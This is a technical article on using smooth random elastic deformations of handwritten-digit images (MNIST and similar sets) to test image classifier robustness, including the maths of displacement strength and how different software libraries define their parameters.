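# Smooth random deformations of handwritten digits as a test of classifier robustness

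## What the test measures and which digit sets it uses

A smooth random deformation bends an image by moving its points random distances, with neighbouring points moving nearly together. The strokes of a handwritten digit curve and its loops flatten or swell, but a person can usually still read it. Researchers use these deformed digits to test image classifiers, which are programs that assign an image one label from a fixed list, in this case the digits 0 to 9. Most of these classifiers are neural networks. They take the image as a grid of grey values, use layers of adjustable weights to compute a score for each digit, and return the digit with the highest score.

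A classifier learns from a training set of correctly labeled images. Its test accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly in a test set that was not used for training. The deformation test measures accuracy again on copies of the test images, deformed with increasing strength. A steep fall in accuracy means that the classifier's answers depend on details of shape that people ignore when they read digits.

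### The digit sets

Most of this work uses MNIST, which Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled by 1994 from scans held by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. Census Bureau employees wrote about half of the digits and high-school students wrote the other half. The makers scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centred it in the full image by its centre of gravity. That leaves a blank margin of roughly four pixels, enough for a moderate warp to move the strokes without pushing them off the edge.

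Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the lost procedure for making MNIST. They found that a rounding error in the last step leaves the average digit half a pixel from the true centre of its frame. Classifiers trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test images, so a shift that no reader would notice can reduce accuracy.

Other groups copied the format so that software written for MNIST would run on their data unchanged. *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) converts the whole NIST archive of 814,255 characters, including letters, and draws several smaller sets from it. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) replaces the digits with product photographs from the online retailer Zalando. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) introduces KMNIST, which has ten classes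 of cursive characters from eighteenth-century books. *Kannada-MNIST* (2019) covers the numerals of a south Indian script, and *Multi-script Handwritten Digit Recognition Using Multi-task Learning* (2021) combines the Kannada numerals with MNIST and with MADBase, a set of Arabic digits. The newest set, *BHDD* (Aung, Htet and colleagues, 2026), contains Burmese digits from more than 150 writers.

| Set | Content | Classes | Training images | Test images |
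|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits 0–9 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| EMNIST Balanced | Digits and letters | 47 | 112,800 | 18,800 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| KMNIST | Cursive Japanese characters | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Kannada-MNIST | Kannada digits | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| MADBase | Arabic digits | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| BHDD | Burmese digits | 10 | 60,000 | 27,561 |

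These datasets share a format, but bending an image can affect its label differently in each. A Burmese 0 is a closed circle and a Burmese 1 is a circle with a small gap. Confusion between the two accounts for 24 of the 47 test errors made by Aung and colleagues' best network, and a warp that closes the gap has arguably changed the digit. In KMNIST, one class can contain several different shapes because classical Japanese had more than one way of writing the same sound. A classifier has to learn each shape separately, and tolerance to bending helps little with that. In Fashion-MNIST, shirts and coats look so alike at this resolution that people score only 83.5%, a figure cited by Clanuwat and colleagues, so a wrong answer on a warped shirt is weak evidence against the classifier.

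### Displacement fields, invariance and stability

Take a handwritten 9, a closed loop with a tail. A displacement field gives every point of the image a horizontal and a vertical shift. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADEF*, write the field as τ and define the warped image by

x^τ(u) = x(u + τ(u)),

so the new image has at point u the grey value that the old image had at the shifted point. If τ is the same everywhere, the whole 9 slides across the frame. If τ grows in proportion to the distance from the centre, the 9 swells or shrinks. A field that changes little between neighbouring pixels produces a smooth deformation: the loop may lean to the left while the tail swings to the right. A field that jumps from pixel to pixel scatters the ink.

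Strong fields can also fold the image. Suppose two points on the tail lie one pixel apart, and the left one moves three pixels to the right while the right one moves only one and a half. The points have now changed places, and the image overlaps itself somewhere between them. Folding depends on the difference between neighbouring shifts, so a field that moves every point five pixels in the same direction never folds the image. A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that never folds the image, because it is one-to-one and a second smooth deformation can undo it. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, note that random fields lose this property when they become too strong, at which point one region of the picture can break into several.

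In principle, a diffeomorphism cannot cut open the loop of a 9 or join the two upper arms of an open 4 to make a 9. This guarantee is weaker on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, because a gap much narrower than a pixel blurs shut. Diffeomorphisms also don't preserve the label in general, since a half-turn is a diffeomorphism and makes a 9 into a 6.

In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (1992), Simard, Le Cun and Denker argued against complete invariance, the property that a transformation leaves the output unchanged. A classifier with full invariance to rotation could not tell 6 from 9. Stability is a weaker property, which requires only that a small deformation change the output slightly. If f(x) is the list of ten scores, the distance between f(x) and f(x^τ) must stay small whenever τ is small.

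In this test, robustness is how much of its accuracy a classifier keeps when the images are changed in a given way. A classifier can be robust even if its scores are not stable. Its score for "9" may drop from 0.99 to 0.60 when the digit is bent, but it still outputs 9. Robustness also means little unless the change is specified. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) ranks MNIST as the least robust of five datasets, two of them medical classification sets. But it tests Gaussian noise, which adds independent random amounts to the inputs, so the ranking doesn't show how robust MNIST classifiers are to bending.

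### Why pixel distance misjudges a warp

The usual way to measure a change to an image is to subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. This works well for noise but gives strange results for warps.

If the tail of the 9 is a vertical stroke one pixel wide and twelve pixels tall, with ink at 1 and paper at 0, moving it one pixel to the right changes twelve pixels from 1 to 0 and twelve from 0 to 1. The Euclidean distance from the original is then √24, about 4.9. Erasing the tail changes only twelve pixels, so the distance is √12, about 3.5. By this measure, a 9 without its tail, which most people would read as a 0, is closer to the original than a 9 whose tail has moved by one pixel. Moving the tail five pixels gives the same distance as moving it one, as long as it meets no other ink.

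By contrast, faint noise produces distance through many changes that are each too small to matter. Random values with a standard deviation of 0.1 on all 784 pixels give a distance of about 2.8. The warp leaves most of the image alone but changes the edges of the strokes by the full range from paper to ink. Real MNIST strokes are wider than one pixel and have grey borders, so a one-pixel shift gives a smaller distance, relative to erasing the stroke, than in this example, though the changes along the edges are still large.

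In Simard and colleagues' classic illustration, a 9 is closer in pixel distance to a 4 than to another 9 with a slightly different slant and thickness. They also shifted an image of a 3 sideways and plotted both distances. Pixel distance rose linearly from the start, while their "tangent distance", which discounts small transformations chosen in advance, stayed very small for shifts of up to two pixels. On digits from US mail envelopes, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar stored image had an error rate of 5.9% with pixel distance and 2.6% with tangent distance, compared with 2.5% for people. The error rate was 3.3% when tangent distance did not discount line thickness, which is not a displacement of the whole figure, so geometry accounts for most of the improvement.

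Pixel distance is still useful, since classifying by it got about 94% of the digits on those envelopes right. *Minimum-Distortion Embedding* (2021) describes it as a poor measure of likeness between images in general but an adequate one when the distance is small. Two images a small pixel distance apart look alike, but a large distance may mean either a different digit or the same digit shifted slightly to the left.

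The alternative is to measure the displacement field itself, either by its largest shift or by its root-mean-square displacement, the typical distance in pixels that it moves a point. This geometric distance agrees much better with what a reader sees. Alaifari and colleagues show an MNIST digit after a small translation, a rotation of ten degrees and a smooth warp. All three copies remain easy to read, although each is far from the original when distance is measured by the largest change in any single pixel. They also caution that two different fields can produce the same picture, because moving points along a straight stroke or within the blank margin adds to the measured displacement without changing the image.

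Leeb (2026), in *On the stability of scale-space metrics*, studies a compromise that compares the images directly but tolerates displacement. Its simplest form is

D(f, g) = Σₖ wₖ ‖Gₖ ∗ (f − g)‖,

where Gₖ blurs the difference between images f and g with a Gaussian of a given width, the widths shrink step by step, and the weights wₖ shrink with them. A one-pixel shift barely alters an image after a blur of ten pixels. Leeb proves that at each sufficiently coarse scale the difference is at most a constant times the largest displacement divided by the blur width, and from this that the total is small when the largest displacement is small. The theorem covers deformations that also adjust brightness to preserve the total amount of ink, which the formula for x^τ above does not do, and the intended use is microscopy rather than digits. As an answer to the problem of the shifted tail it is nonetheless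 the right kind of measure.

### From extra training data to a test

Warped digits were first used as training data. The 1992 paper on tangent distance had already mentioned "rubber sheet" deformations as a possible extension. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, made such deformations by smoothing random noise and added the warped digits to the training set, which lowered the error on ordinary digits. They justified the method by postulating that handwriting varies through "uncontrolled oscillations of the hand muscles, dampened by inertia". This assumption was plausible but not based on measurement, and it has no obvious counterpart for photographs of shoes. Later researchers used such images to test classifiers. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) is a benchmark of 15 kinds of altered test digits. Its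 main set excludes the elastic transform, which appears among 16 further alterations. *RECAP* (2026) trains its models on clean MNIST alone and tests them on 15 alterations at five strengths, including the elastic transform. This second collection is also called MNIST-C, so scores under that name are comparable only if the lists of alterations match.

### Random draws and worst-case searches

The test described so far warps the test digits with many random displacement fields, generated by a fixed procedure that does not use the classifier, and counts the errors. The average error rate estimates how often deformations of that kind and size cause a mistake.

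A worst-case search uses the classifier to find a deformation field that makes it fail. ADef, the method of Alaifari and colleagues, computes how the classifier's scores respond to small shifts at each pixel, deforms the digit in the direction that favours a wrong label, and repeats until the classifier's answer changes. They ran it on two networks with 98.99% and 98.91% accuracy on clean MNIST. It succeeded on 99.85% and 99.51% of the digits each network had classified correctly, and the largest shift in each successful field averaged only about 1.2 and 1.1 pixels.

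Those figures are compatible with a good score on random warps. If one in ten thousand deformation fields of a given size fooled the classifier on a particular 9, random testing would almost never find one, while a competent search might find one every time. The average score on random warps is the natural measure for a machine that reads hurried handwriting, but it offers little reassurance where someone may alter a digit on purpose. A search can also miss fields that fool the classifier, so failing to find one does not prove that none exist.

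### Why a nearly solved dataset is still useful

There is little left to measure on clean MNIST digits. Several groups have passed 99.7% accuracy, a level at which, as Cohen and colleagues remark, one may begin to doubt the labels themselves. This high accuracy is useful for a deformation test, because if a network classifies almost every clean digit correctly, nearly all of its errors on warped digits are caused by the warp.

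A classifier that scores near 100% on clean digits can also lose much of its accuracy when the digits are altered. In Mu and Gilmer's experiments, a plain convolutional network, which scans the image with small learned filters, scored 99.22% on clean digits and averaged 91.21% over 15 alterations. It scored 98.26% under one type of noise but only 56.33% when the digits were shifted. Mu and Gilmer set the strength of each alteration by hand, so these results do not show that shifts are inherently worse than noise.

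MNIST is still useful for comparing classifiers despite its age and heavy use. Its makers originally prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the missing 50,000 and tried established methods on them. A small convolutional network had an error rate of 1.08% on these digits, against 0.82% on the original 10,000, but the ranking of methods remained broadly reliable. They attribute this to testing every method on the same digits. At an error rate near 1%, chance alone gives an uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points on 10,000 images. A direct comparison on the same images can detect a difference of 0.04 points if one classifier gets four digits wrong that the other classifies correctly, and the reverse never happens. A deformation test can keep this benefit by giving every classifier the same digits with the same warps.

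MNIST cannot represent vision in general. Each image shows one centred, light digit on an empty dark background, with no texture, clutter or change of viewpoint, and the digit is 20 pixels tall. Some methods for making classifiers robust also work differently on MNIST than on photographs. Mu and Gilmer found that networks trained to resist worst-case pixel noise did worse than the plain network on their altered digits, although earlier work had found that such training helps on altered colour photographs. The likely reason is that MNIST pixels, unlike those in photographs, are almost all close to black or white, so a network can remove small pixel changes by rounding each grey value to one or the other.

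## Making a deformation by smoothing random noise

Simard and colleagues described their method for deforming digits in less than a page of their 2003 paper, which developers of image software still cite. The method has five steps.

1. For each pixel, draw two independent random numbers uniformly between −1 and 1. These are the raw horizontal and vertical shifts.
2. Blur the horizontal shifts with a Gaussian of standard deviation σ pixels, then do the same with the vertical shifts. The blur replaces every shift by a weighted average of the shifts around it.
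3. Multiply all the shifts by the scaling factor α.
4. For each pixel of the new image, add its shift to its position and read the grey value of the original image there, interpolating between pixels.
5. Where that position falls outside the frame, use the background value, which is 0 in MNIST.

Step 2 blurs the shifts, not the picture. The shifts of two adjacent pixels are averages of almost the same random numbers, so they are almost equal. Only step 1 is random, so a tester who stores the random numbers can repeat exactly the same warps for every classifier.

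### Reading the image between its pixels

A random shift is almost never a whole number of pixels, so step 4 needs a grey value for a point that lies between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation estimates it by moving in a straight line between the known values, first horizontally and then vertically. In Simard and colleagues' example, a pixel A at position (0, 0) has a horizontal shift of 1.75 and a vertical shift of −0.5. The point (1.75, −0.5) lies among these four grey levels of the original image:

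| | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 3 | 7 |
| y = −1 | 5 | 9 |

The point is three quarters of the way from the left column to the right one. Interpolating along the upper row gives 3 + 0.75 × (7 − 3) = 6, and along the lower row 5 + 0.75 × (9 − 5) = 8. The point is halfway between the rows, so pixel A of the new image gets the grey level 8 + 0.5 × (6 − 8) = 7.

Pixel A takes its value from a point to its right, so the ink there moves left. This agrees with the formula x(u + τ(u)) given earlier, although Simard and colleagues describe a shift of +1 as moving every pixel to the right. The sign hardly matters for random fields, since a field and its opposite are equally likely. Reading each new pixel's value from the old image gives every pixel exactly one value, whereas pushing the ink forward would leave some pixels empty and write to others twice.

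Interpolation also usually makes a digit's edges slightly softer. If a vertical stroke is one pixel wide with ink at 1, shifting it sideways by half a pixel turns it into two columns at 0.5. The effect is milder on real MNIST strokes. Simard and colleagues mention bicubic and spline interpolation as alternatives, but they found bilinear interpolation good enough for their images, which were 29 by 29 pixels to fit the layers of their network.

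### What the smoothing width does

The smoothing width σ determines over what distance the points of the image move together. If the blur is Gaussian, the correlation between the shifts of two points d pixels apart is

exp(−d² / 4σ²),

where 1 means that the two points move identically and 0 that their shifts are unrelated. The table gives this correlation for adjacent pixels, for points five pixels apart on a stroke, and for the top and bottom of a digit.

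| σ (pixels) | 1 pixel apart | 5 pixels apart | 20 pixels apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

At σ = 0.01 the blur has no effect. Each pixel takes its value from a place unrelated to those its neighbors use, and the digit breaks up into scattered dots. Some users want this effect, and Albumentations, a Python library for altering training images, has a separate function for it called PixelSpread, which moves each pixel independently by up to two pixels in each direction. At σ = 4 a short piece of stroke moves mostly as a unit while the top and bottom of the digit move independently, which bends the digit. Larger values produce broader bends. Simard and colleagues note that as σ grows, the deformation approaches an affine one (a combination of shifting, stretching, turning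 and slanting) and finally a translation of the whole image.

This last stage is visible only if α grows with σ. The raw numbers average zero, so a very wide blur cancels them almost completely, and at a fixed α the digit barely moves.

Simard and colleagues' advice on σ looks inconsistent. They describe σ = 8 in their figure of example fields as matching "the properties of the hand" and σ = 4 as having "too much variability", yet their best results on MNIST came from σ = 4 with α = 34. This may be partly because they chose the training values by accuracy on 10,000 digits held back from the training set, and a deformation can go beyond what a hand would do and still be useful in training. They also don't give the α used in the figure. If α was the same for both fields, the points at σ = 4 moved twice as far as at σ = 8, and the shifts of neighbouring pixels differed by four times as much.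 The figure would then show a difference in strength as well as in smoothness. Whatever the α, the figure is weak evidence about real handwriting, because they judged that σ = 8 resembles the hand by how the pictures look.

### How far the points move

The distance moved depends on the raw noise as well as on α, so α = 34 does not mean that anything moves 34 pixels. Each noise value is drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], so it has a mean of zero, a variance of 1/3, and a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.577.

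The blur replaces it by a weighted average of independent numbers. If the weights are wₖ and sum to 1, the variance of the average is (1/3) Σ wₖ². For a Gaussian in two dimensions the sum of the squared weights is close to an integral with a simple value:

Σ wₖ² ≈ 1 / (4πσ²).

The blur thus reduces the variance as much as a plain average over 4πσ² pixels would. That is about 201 pixels at σ = 4 and 804 at σ = 8, slightly more than the 784 pixels of a whole MNIST image. Taking the square root and multiplying by α gives the standard deviation of the shift along one axis, in pixels:

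s ≈ α × (1/√3) × 1/(2σ√π) ≈ 0.163 α/σ.

The horizontal and vertical shifts are independent and equally strong, so the root-mean-square displacement is √2 times as large:

d ≈ 0.230 α/σ.

With α = 34 and σ = 4, the root-mean-square displacement is 1.38 pixels per axis and about 1.96 pixels in total. Doubling σ to 8 halves these values to 0.69 and 0.98. Raising σ at constant α therefore makes deformations weaker as well as smoother, and a rise in accuracy may come from either change. Keeping the total root-mean-square displacement at d pixels while changing σ requires α ≈ 4.34 dσ. For a displacement of one pixel, α is about 17 at σ = 4 and about 35 at σ = 8.

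Each shift is an average of many random numbers, so its distribution is close to normal whatever the distribution of the raw noise. At α = 34 and σ = 4, about 5% of points move farther than 3.4 pixels, and between 1% and 2% move farther than the four-pixel margin around an MNIST digit. The formula is accurate when σ is about 1 or more. Below that, the blur averages very few pixels, and as σ approaches zero the standard deviation per axis levels off at 0.577α, which is almost 20 pixels for α = 34.

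Two other effects make the actual strength differ from the formula's value. The first occurs near the edge of the frame, where the blur needs random numbers from outside it. If the program fills the space outside with zeros, the shifts are smaller by a factor of √2 in the middle of an edge and by a factor of 2 in a corner. If it mirrors the noise at the edge instead, they are larger by the same factors. For α = 34 and σ = 4 on a 28-pixel image, the root-mean-square displacement over the whole frame is about 1.80 pixels with zeros and 2.45 with mirroring. Over the central box of 20 by 20 pixels, which contains the digit, the values are much closer, about 1.94 and 2.07.

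The second effect is random variation between fields. At σ = 4 the image has room for only about eight independent bends, so the strength of a single field typically differs from the average by 15 to 20%. This variation grows with σ. As a result, some digits in a test at one nominal strength get a noticeably stronger warp than others.

### Fields normalised before scaling

The arithmetic above assumes that α multiplies the blurred noise directly, but Simard and colleagues may have normalised the noise first. They note that the blurred values are small, describe how the field looks "if we normalize" it to a norm of 1, and then say that α multiplies the displacement fields, without saying whether they mean the normalised ones.

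Normalising cannot mean giving each point a typical shift of one pixel, because α = 34 would then move the digit out of a frame 29 pixels wide. If the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared shifts in the image, α = 34 gives a root-mean-square displacement of 34/29, or about 1.17 pixels. If each axis has its own norm, the displacement is 1.66 pixels. Without normalising, it is the 1.96 pixels derived above. The remaining readings all put the 2003 deformations between one and two pixels, but changing σ affects the size of the displacement only if there is no normalising.

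In *Understanding data augmentation for classification*, Wong, Gatt and colleagues (2016) use α for the displacement in pixels, which Simard and colleagues' α of 34 cannot be. They define a field that assigns a unit vector to each pixel and multiply it by α. On MNIST they chose α = 1.2 and σ = 20, based on the accuracy of a classifier that was quick to train. Their deformation moves points more than half as far as Simard and colleagues' does, despite the much smaller α. The two differ more in the kind of movement. The correlations in the table above suggest that with σ = 20 on a 28-pixel image, most of the movement is a shift of the whole digit.

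Scaling every vector to length one, as the definition literally requires, also makes the field less smooth. A smoothed random field usually contains some points where both shifts pass through zero. The direction of movement turns through a full circle around such a point, so neighbouring pixels there move sharply apart or together if all the vectors have equal length. Dividing the whole field by one number avoids this and keeps the field as smooth as the blur made it.

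Copying a setting from one convention to the other can invalidate a test without producing an error message. In the plain recipe, Wong and colleagues' α = 1.2 and σ = 20 would move points by about a hundredth of a pixel, so every classifier would appear perfectly robust. Reproducing their 1.2-pixel displacement requires α ≈ 104 according to the formula. If the program fills the area outside the image with zeros, the right value is nearer 170, because a blur of 20 pixels extends past the edge from every point in the image.

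### The same setting in different software

Software implementations also differ in their unit of length. *Elastic transformation of an image in Python*, a short script by the GitHub user walterreade, follows the plain recipe. It blurs uniform noise with a function from the scientific computing library SciPy, filling the area outside the image with zeros, and multiplies the result by α, so Simard and colleagues' value of 34 needs no conversion. The medical-imaging library mednet uses the same convention and describes α as a multiplier for the output of the Gaussian filter.

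torchvision, the image library of the machine-learning framework PyTorch, also draws uniform noise between −1 and 1 and blurs it, but then multiplies it by α divided by the image size. The code that performs the warp in torchvision measures position from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other, so one pixel is 2 divided by the image size. The size cancels, and the shift in pixels comes to α/2 times the blurred noise. A user who wants the 2003 deformation has to enter α = 68. None of this is apparent from the documentation of PyTorch's *ElasticTransform*, where α is just the "magnitude of displacements", without a unit.

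Kornia, another image library for PyTorch, uses the same coordinates from −1 to 1 but does not divide by the image size. Its α is therefore in units of half the image width, which is 14 pixels for MNIST, so an α of 34 pixels becomes 34/14 ≈ 2.43. Entering 34 would make the deformation 14 times too strong. The same α moves points eight times as many pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide as in a digit image 28 pixels wide, whereas in torchvision the distance in pixels does not depend on image size.

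| Program | Shift in pixels on a 28-pixel image | α equal to 34 in the 2003 recipe | Default setting | Root-mean-square displacement at default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walterreade's script | α × blurred noise | 34 | none | – |
| torchvision | α/2 × blurred noise | 68 | α = 50, σ = 5 | 1.15 pixels |
| Kornia | 14α × blurred noise | 2.43 | α = 1, σ = 32 | 0.10 pixels |

The last column uses the formula for d and noise between −1 and 1. Kornia's default setting hardly changes a digit, so it would not be a useful test of robustness. The user must also supply the noise, and the examples in Kornia's documentation use random numbers between 0 and 1. These average 0.5 instead of zero, and blurring does not remove the average. With α = 2.43 and σ = 4, such noise would shift the middle of the image by about 17 pixels along each axis, and most of the digit would disappear from view.

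Other libraries define α less precisely. Keras has defaults of α = 20 and σ = 5 and describes α as a factor controlling the intensity. The connectomics library, which is for microscope images of nerve tissue, describes α as the "maximum pixel-moving distance" and has defaults of α = 10 and σ = 4. If the code only blurs and multiplies, this description is correct, because an average of numbers between −1 and 1 can never exceed 1, so no shift along an axis can exceed α. But it is of little use, because the typical shift per axis would be only 0.4 pixels.

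The meaning of α can also change between versions of one library. An older version of Albumentations' *ElasticTransform*, with parameters α and σ, drew its noise from a normal distribution by default and offered uniform noise as an option. If the normal noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the program does not rescale the field, the deformation is √3 times as strong as with uniform noise at the same α. The documentation recommends normal noise for "more natural deformations". After a blur of several pixels, both kinds of field are close to normal, so they should look nearly identical once their strengths match.

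On 25 August 2026 the developers replaced this method in Albumentations' *Release 2.4.3* (2026), keeping the function's name but removing both parameters. In the current version the user sets a range for the displacement as a fraction of the distance between the first and last pixel centres, which is 27 pixels for MNIST. The default range of 0.02 to 0.05 corresponds to 0.54 to 1.35 pixels. The displacements now come from a smooth curve through a coarse grid of random values, seven by seven by default, instead of from blurred noise. The program also rejects settings above a limit that depends on the grid. For the default grid the limit is about 0.066, or 1.8 pixels on a digit, so the 2003 setting of 1.96 pixels appears to require a coarser grid. A paper that uses "ElasticTransform from Albumentations" now needs to give the version to identify the deformation.

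### A short program and what to report

The following pseudocode uses the plain recipe and returns the strength of the field it has drawn.

```
function elastic_warp(image, alpha, sigma):
    for axis in (x, y):
        noise = independent uniform numbers in [-1, 1], one per pixel
        shift[axis] = alpha * gaussian_blur(noise, sigma, outside = 0)

    for each pixel (x, y):
        new_image(x, y) = bilinear(image,
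                                   x + shift[x](x, y),
                                   y + shift[y](x, y),
                                   outside = 0)

    rms = sqrt(mean over pixels of shift[x]^2 + shift[y]^2)
    return new_image, rms
```

The most useful number to publish is this root-mean-square displacement in pixels, averaged over all the fields in the test, together with σ and the image size. It has the same meaning in every library, and a reader can compare it with the width of a stroke. Measuring it from the fields is safer than calculating it from α and σ, because the measurement includes the effects of the border and any rescaling inside the software. In a library where positions run from −1 to 1, the tester has to multiply the shifts by half the image width to convert them to pixels. It also helps to say whether the average covers the whole frame or only the central box.

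A tester can also divide each field by its own root-mean-square displacement and multiply it by the desired one. This removes the 15 to 20% variation between fields, so every digit gets a warp of exactly the stated strength. With a fixed α, some warps are weaker and some stronger than the stated average. Either choice is reasonable, but the two can give different accuracies at the same average strength, particularly where accuracy falls steeply, so testers should report which one they used.

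## Other ways to generate a smooth random deformation

A tester can also build the field from smooth waves instead of blurring a rough field. The number and size of the waves then determine how the image bends. Petrini and colleagues use sine waves, with a temperature T that sets the strength of the deformation and a cutoff c that sets the highest spatial frequency. Their method keeps the edge of the image fixed.

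### A field built from sine waves

Let u and v be the horizontal and vertical position in the image, each running from 0 at one edge to 1 at the opposite edge. The horizontal shift is

τᵤ(u, v) = Σ Cᵢⱼ sin(iπu) sin(jπv),

where i and j are whole numbers from 1 upwards. The vertical shift has the same form, with coefficients Dᵢⱼ of its own. All the terms are zero along the border, so the frame stays still. The coefficients are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²), and the sum includes only the terms with i² + j² ≤ c². The shifts come out as fractions of the image width, so on an MNIST digit they have to be multiplied by 28 to give pixels.

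The term with i = j = 1 moves the whole interior in one direction, most strongly at the centre. With i = 1 and j = 2, the top half moves one way and the bottom half the other. With i = j = 2, neighbouring quarters of the image move in opposite directions. Higher values of i and j give narrower bends, and the variance rule makes these weaker.

That rule follows from a principle in statistical physics. Petrini and colleagues measure the amount of bending by the squared gradient of the field, which adds up the squares of all the rates at which the shifts change across the image. For sine waves it has a simple form:

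‖∇τ‖² = (π²/4) Σ (i² + j²)(Cᵢⱼ² + Dᵢⱼ²).

They fix the average of this quantity and choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out one that satisfies the constraint. For a sum of squares, it is well known that the coefficients are then independent and normal, and that every term contributes the same average amount to the total. The variance of Cᵢⱼ is therefore T/(i² + j²), where T is the same for all i and j. Temperature fixes the average energy of each independent motion in a gas in the same way.

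Under this distribution, two fields with the same squared gradient are equally likely, whatever their shapes. The method is the most random only in this sense. The derivation doesn't take handwriting into account, and some bends may well be more common than others in real handwriting. Petrini and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no data, unlike methods that learn typical deformations from a training set.

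The cutoff is a separate choice, and without it the fields would hardly be smooth. A 28 by 28 pixel grid allows 784 terms per axis, and each contributes equally to the squared gradient. The four broadest terms would contribute about 0.5% of the total, and fine ripples would contribute most of the rest.

### A worked example for MNIST

With c = 3, only those four terms remain, because the next pair, i = 1 and j = 3, gives i² + j² = 10, which exceeds c² = 9.

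| i, j | i² + j² | Weight 1/(i² + j²) | Typical peak shift per axis at T = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.99 pixels |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.62 pixels |
| 2, 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.62 pixels |
| 2, 2 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.49 pixels |

The weights sum to 1.025. Each squared sine averages one half over the image, so the product of two averages one quarter, and there are two axes. For an image n pixels wide, the root-mean-square displacement d is therefore given by

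d² = (n²T/2) Σ 1/(i² + j²).

A displacement of one pixel requires T = 2/(784 × 1.025), or about 0.0025.

Petrini and colleagues also give a shorter formula for large c, which replaces the sum by an integral:

d² ≈ (π/4) n² T ln c.

For the same digit this gives T ≈ 0.0015, which moves points by only 0.77 pixels on average over the image. The error depends on the cutoff and not directly on the image size, but a small image limits how high the cutoff can be. The error also shrinks slowly as the cutoff rises. At c = 15 the formula still gives a T 22% too low, so for digits it is better to compute the sum directly.

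Their paper can also mislead because its main text defines the displacement at the centre of the image, while its appendix averages over the whole image. The two agree for very large c. At c = 3 and T = 0.0025, however, the average over the image is 1 pixel and the value at the centre is 1.40, because the border does not move and so lowers the average. Over the central box of 20 by 20 pixels, which holds the digit, the average is 1.31. Each field is determined by so few random coefficients that its strength typically differs from the average by nearly 30%, compared with 15 to 20% for blurred noise at σ = 4, so rescaling each field to the desired displacement matters more here.

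Petrini and colleagues mostly used bilinear interpolation to estimate grey values between pixels. They checked their results with a second method, which places a narrow Gaussian on every pixel and takes a weighted average. This method blurs the image even when the displacement is zero, so they compared those warped images with an original blurred in the same way, to separate the effect of the warp from that of the blur.

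### Converting between generators

A tester who wants to compare results from two generators has to match both the root-mean-square displacement d and the root-mean-square gradient g, which describes how much the shifts of neighbouring points differ. g is the square root of the mean squared gradient, averaged over the image and over many fields. It has no unit because it is measured in pixels of shift per pixel of distance.

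For blurred noise the two are closely related. The correlation exp(−r²/4σ²) between points r pixels apart implies that each of the four rates of change (two shifts, two directions) has variance d²/4σ². Adding the four gives

g = d/σ.

So the ratio d/g of any generator is the smoothing width of the blurred noise that bends the image equally gently. For the sine series with N terms per axis, the squared gradient averages π²TN/2, and the ratio is

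σ ≈ (n/π) √(Σ 1/(i² + j²) / N).

T cancels, so the cutoff alone determines the equivalent smoothing width. With c = 3, the gradient at one pixel of displacement is about 0.22 and the equivalent σ is about 4.5 pixels. This corresponds to α ≈ 20 in Simard and colleagues' recipe without normalisation. The table shows the same calculation for the three cutoffs that Petrini and colleagues used on MNIST, with a 28-pixel image and a displacement of one pixel.

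| c | Terms per axis | T from the exact sum | T from the large-c formula | Gradient | Equivalent σ (pixels) | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 13 |
| 15 | 162 | 0.00077 | 0.00060 | 0.78 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

The deformations in the three rows move points equally far, but they are very different tests. At c = 3 a stroke bends as a whole, while at c = 15 the shifts of adjacent pixels differ so much that the image is likely to fold somewhere.

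Two generators with the same d and g can still move the digit by different amounts. Blurred noise moves the digit about as far as the rest of the frame, but the sine series moves the digit more because it holds the border still. A fairer comparison matches the displacement over the central box, which lowers T from 0.0025 to about 0.0015 for the sine series with c = 3. The large-c formula gives a similar value, but only by coincidence.

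### Random control points

In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) placed an evenly spaced grid of control points on the image and shifted each one at random, by at most C pixels in each direction. They filled in the shifts everywhere else with a thin-plate spline, which is the surface through the given points that bends least, like a thin sheet of metal. They used 5 by 5 points and C = 10 for ImageNet photographs, and 3 by 3 points and C = 2 for the much smaller CIFAR-10 photographs. They also made artificial tasks from MNIST in which every class consisted of warped copies of a single digit, with C from 1 to 4.

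If the shifts are uniform between −C and C along each axis, the root-mean-square displacement at the control points is 0.82C, which is 1.6 pixels at C = 2 and 3.3 at C = 4. It is usually lower between the points, because the spline there averages several independent shifts. The grid therefore determines which parts of every image tend to move more than others. The number of points controls how smooth the deformation is, in place of the smoothing width σ. A published value of C therefore doesn't fully specify the deformation without the grid, and finding the equivalent σ requires measuring d and g on the finished fields.

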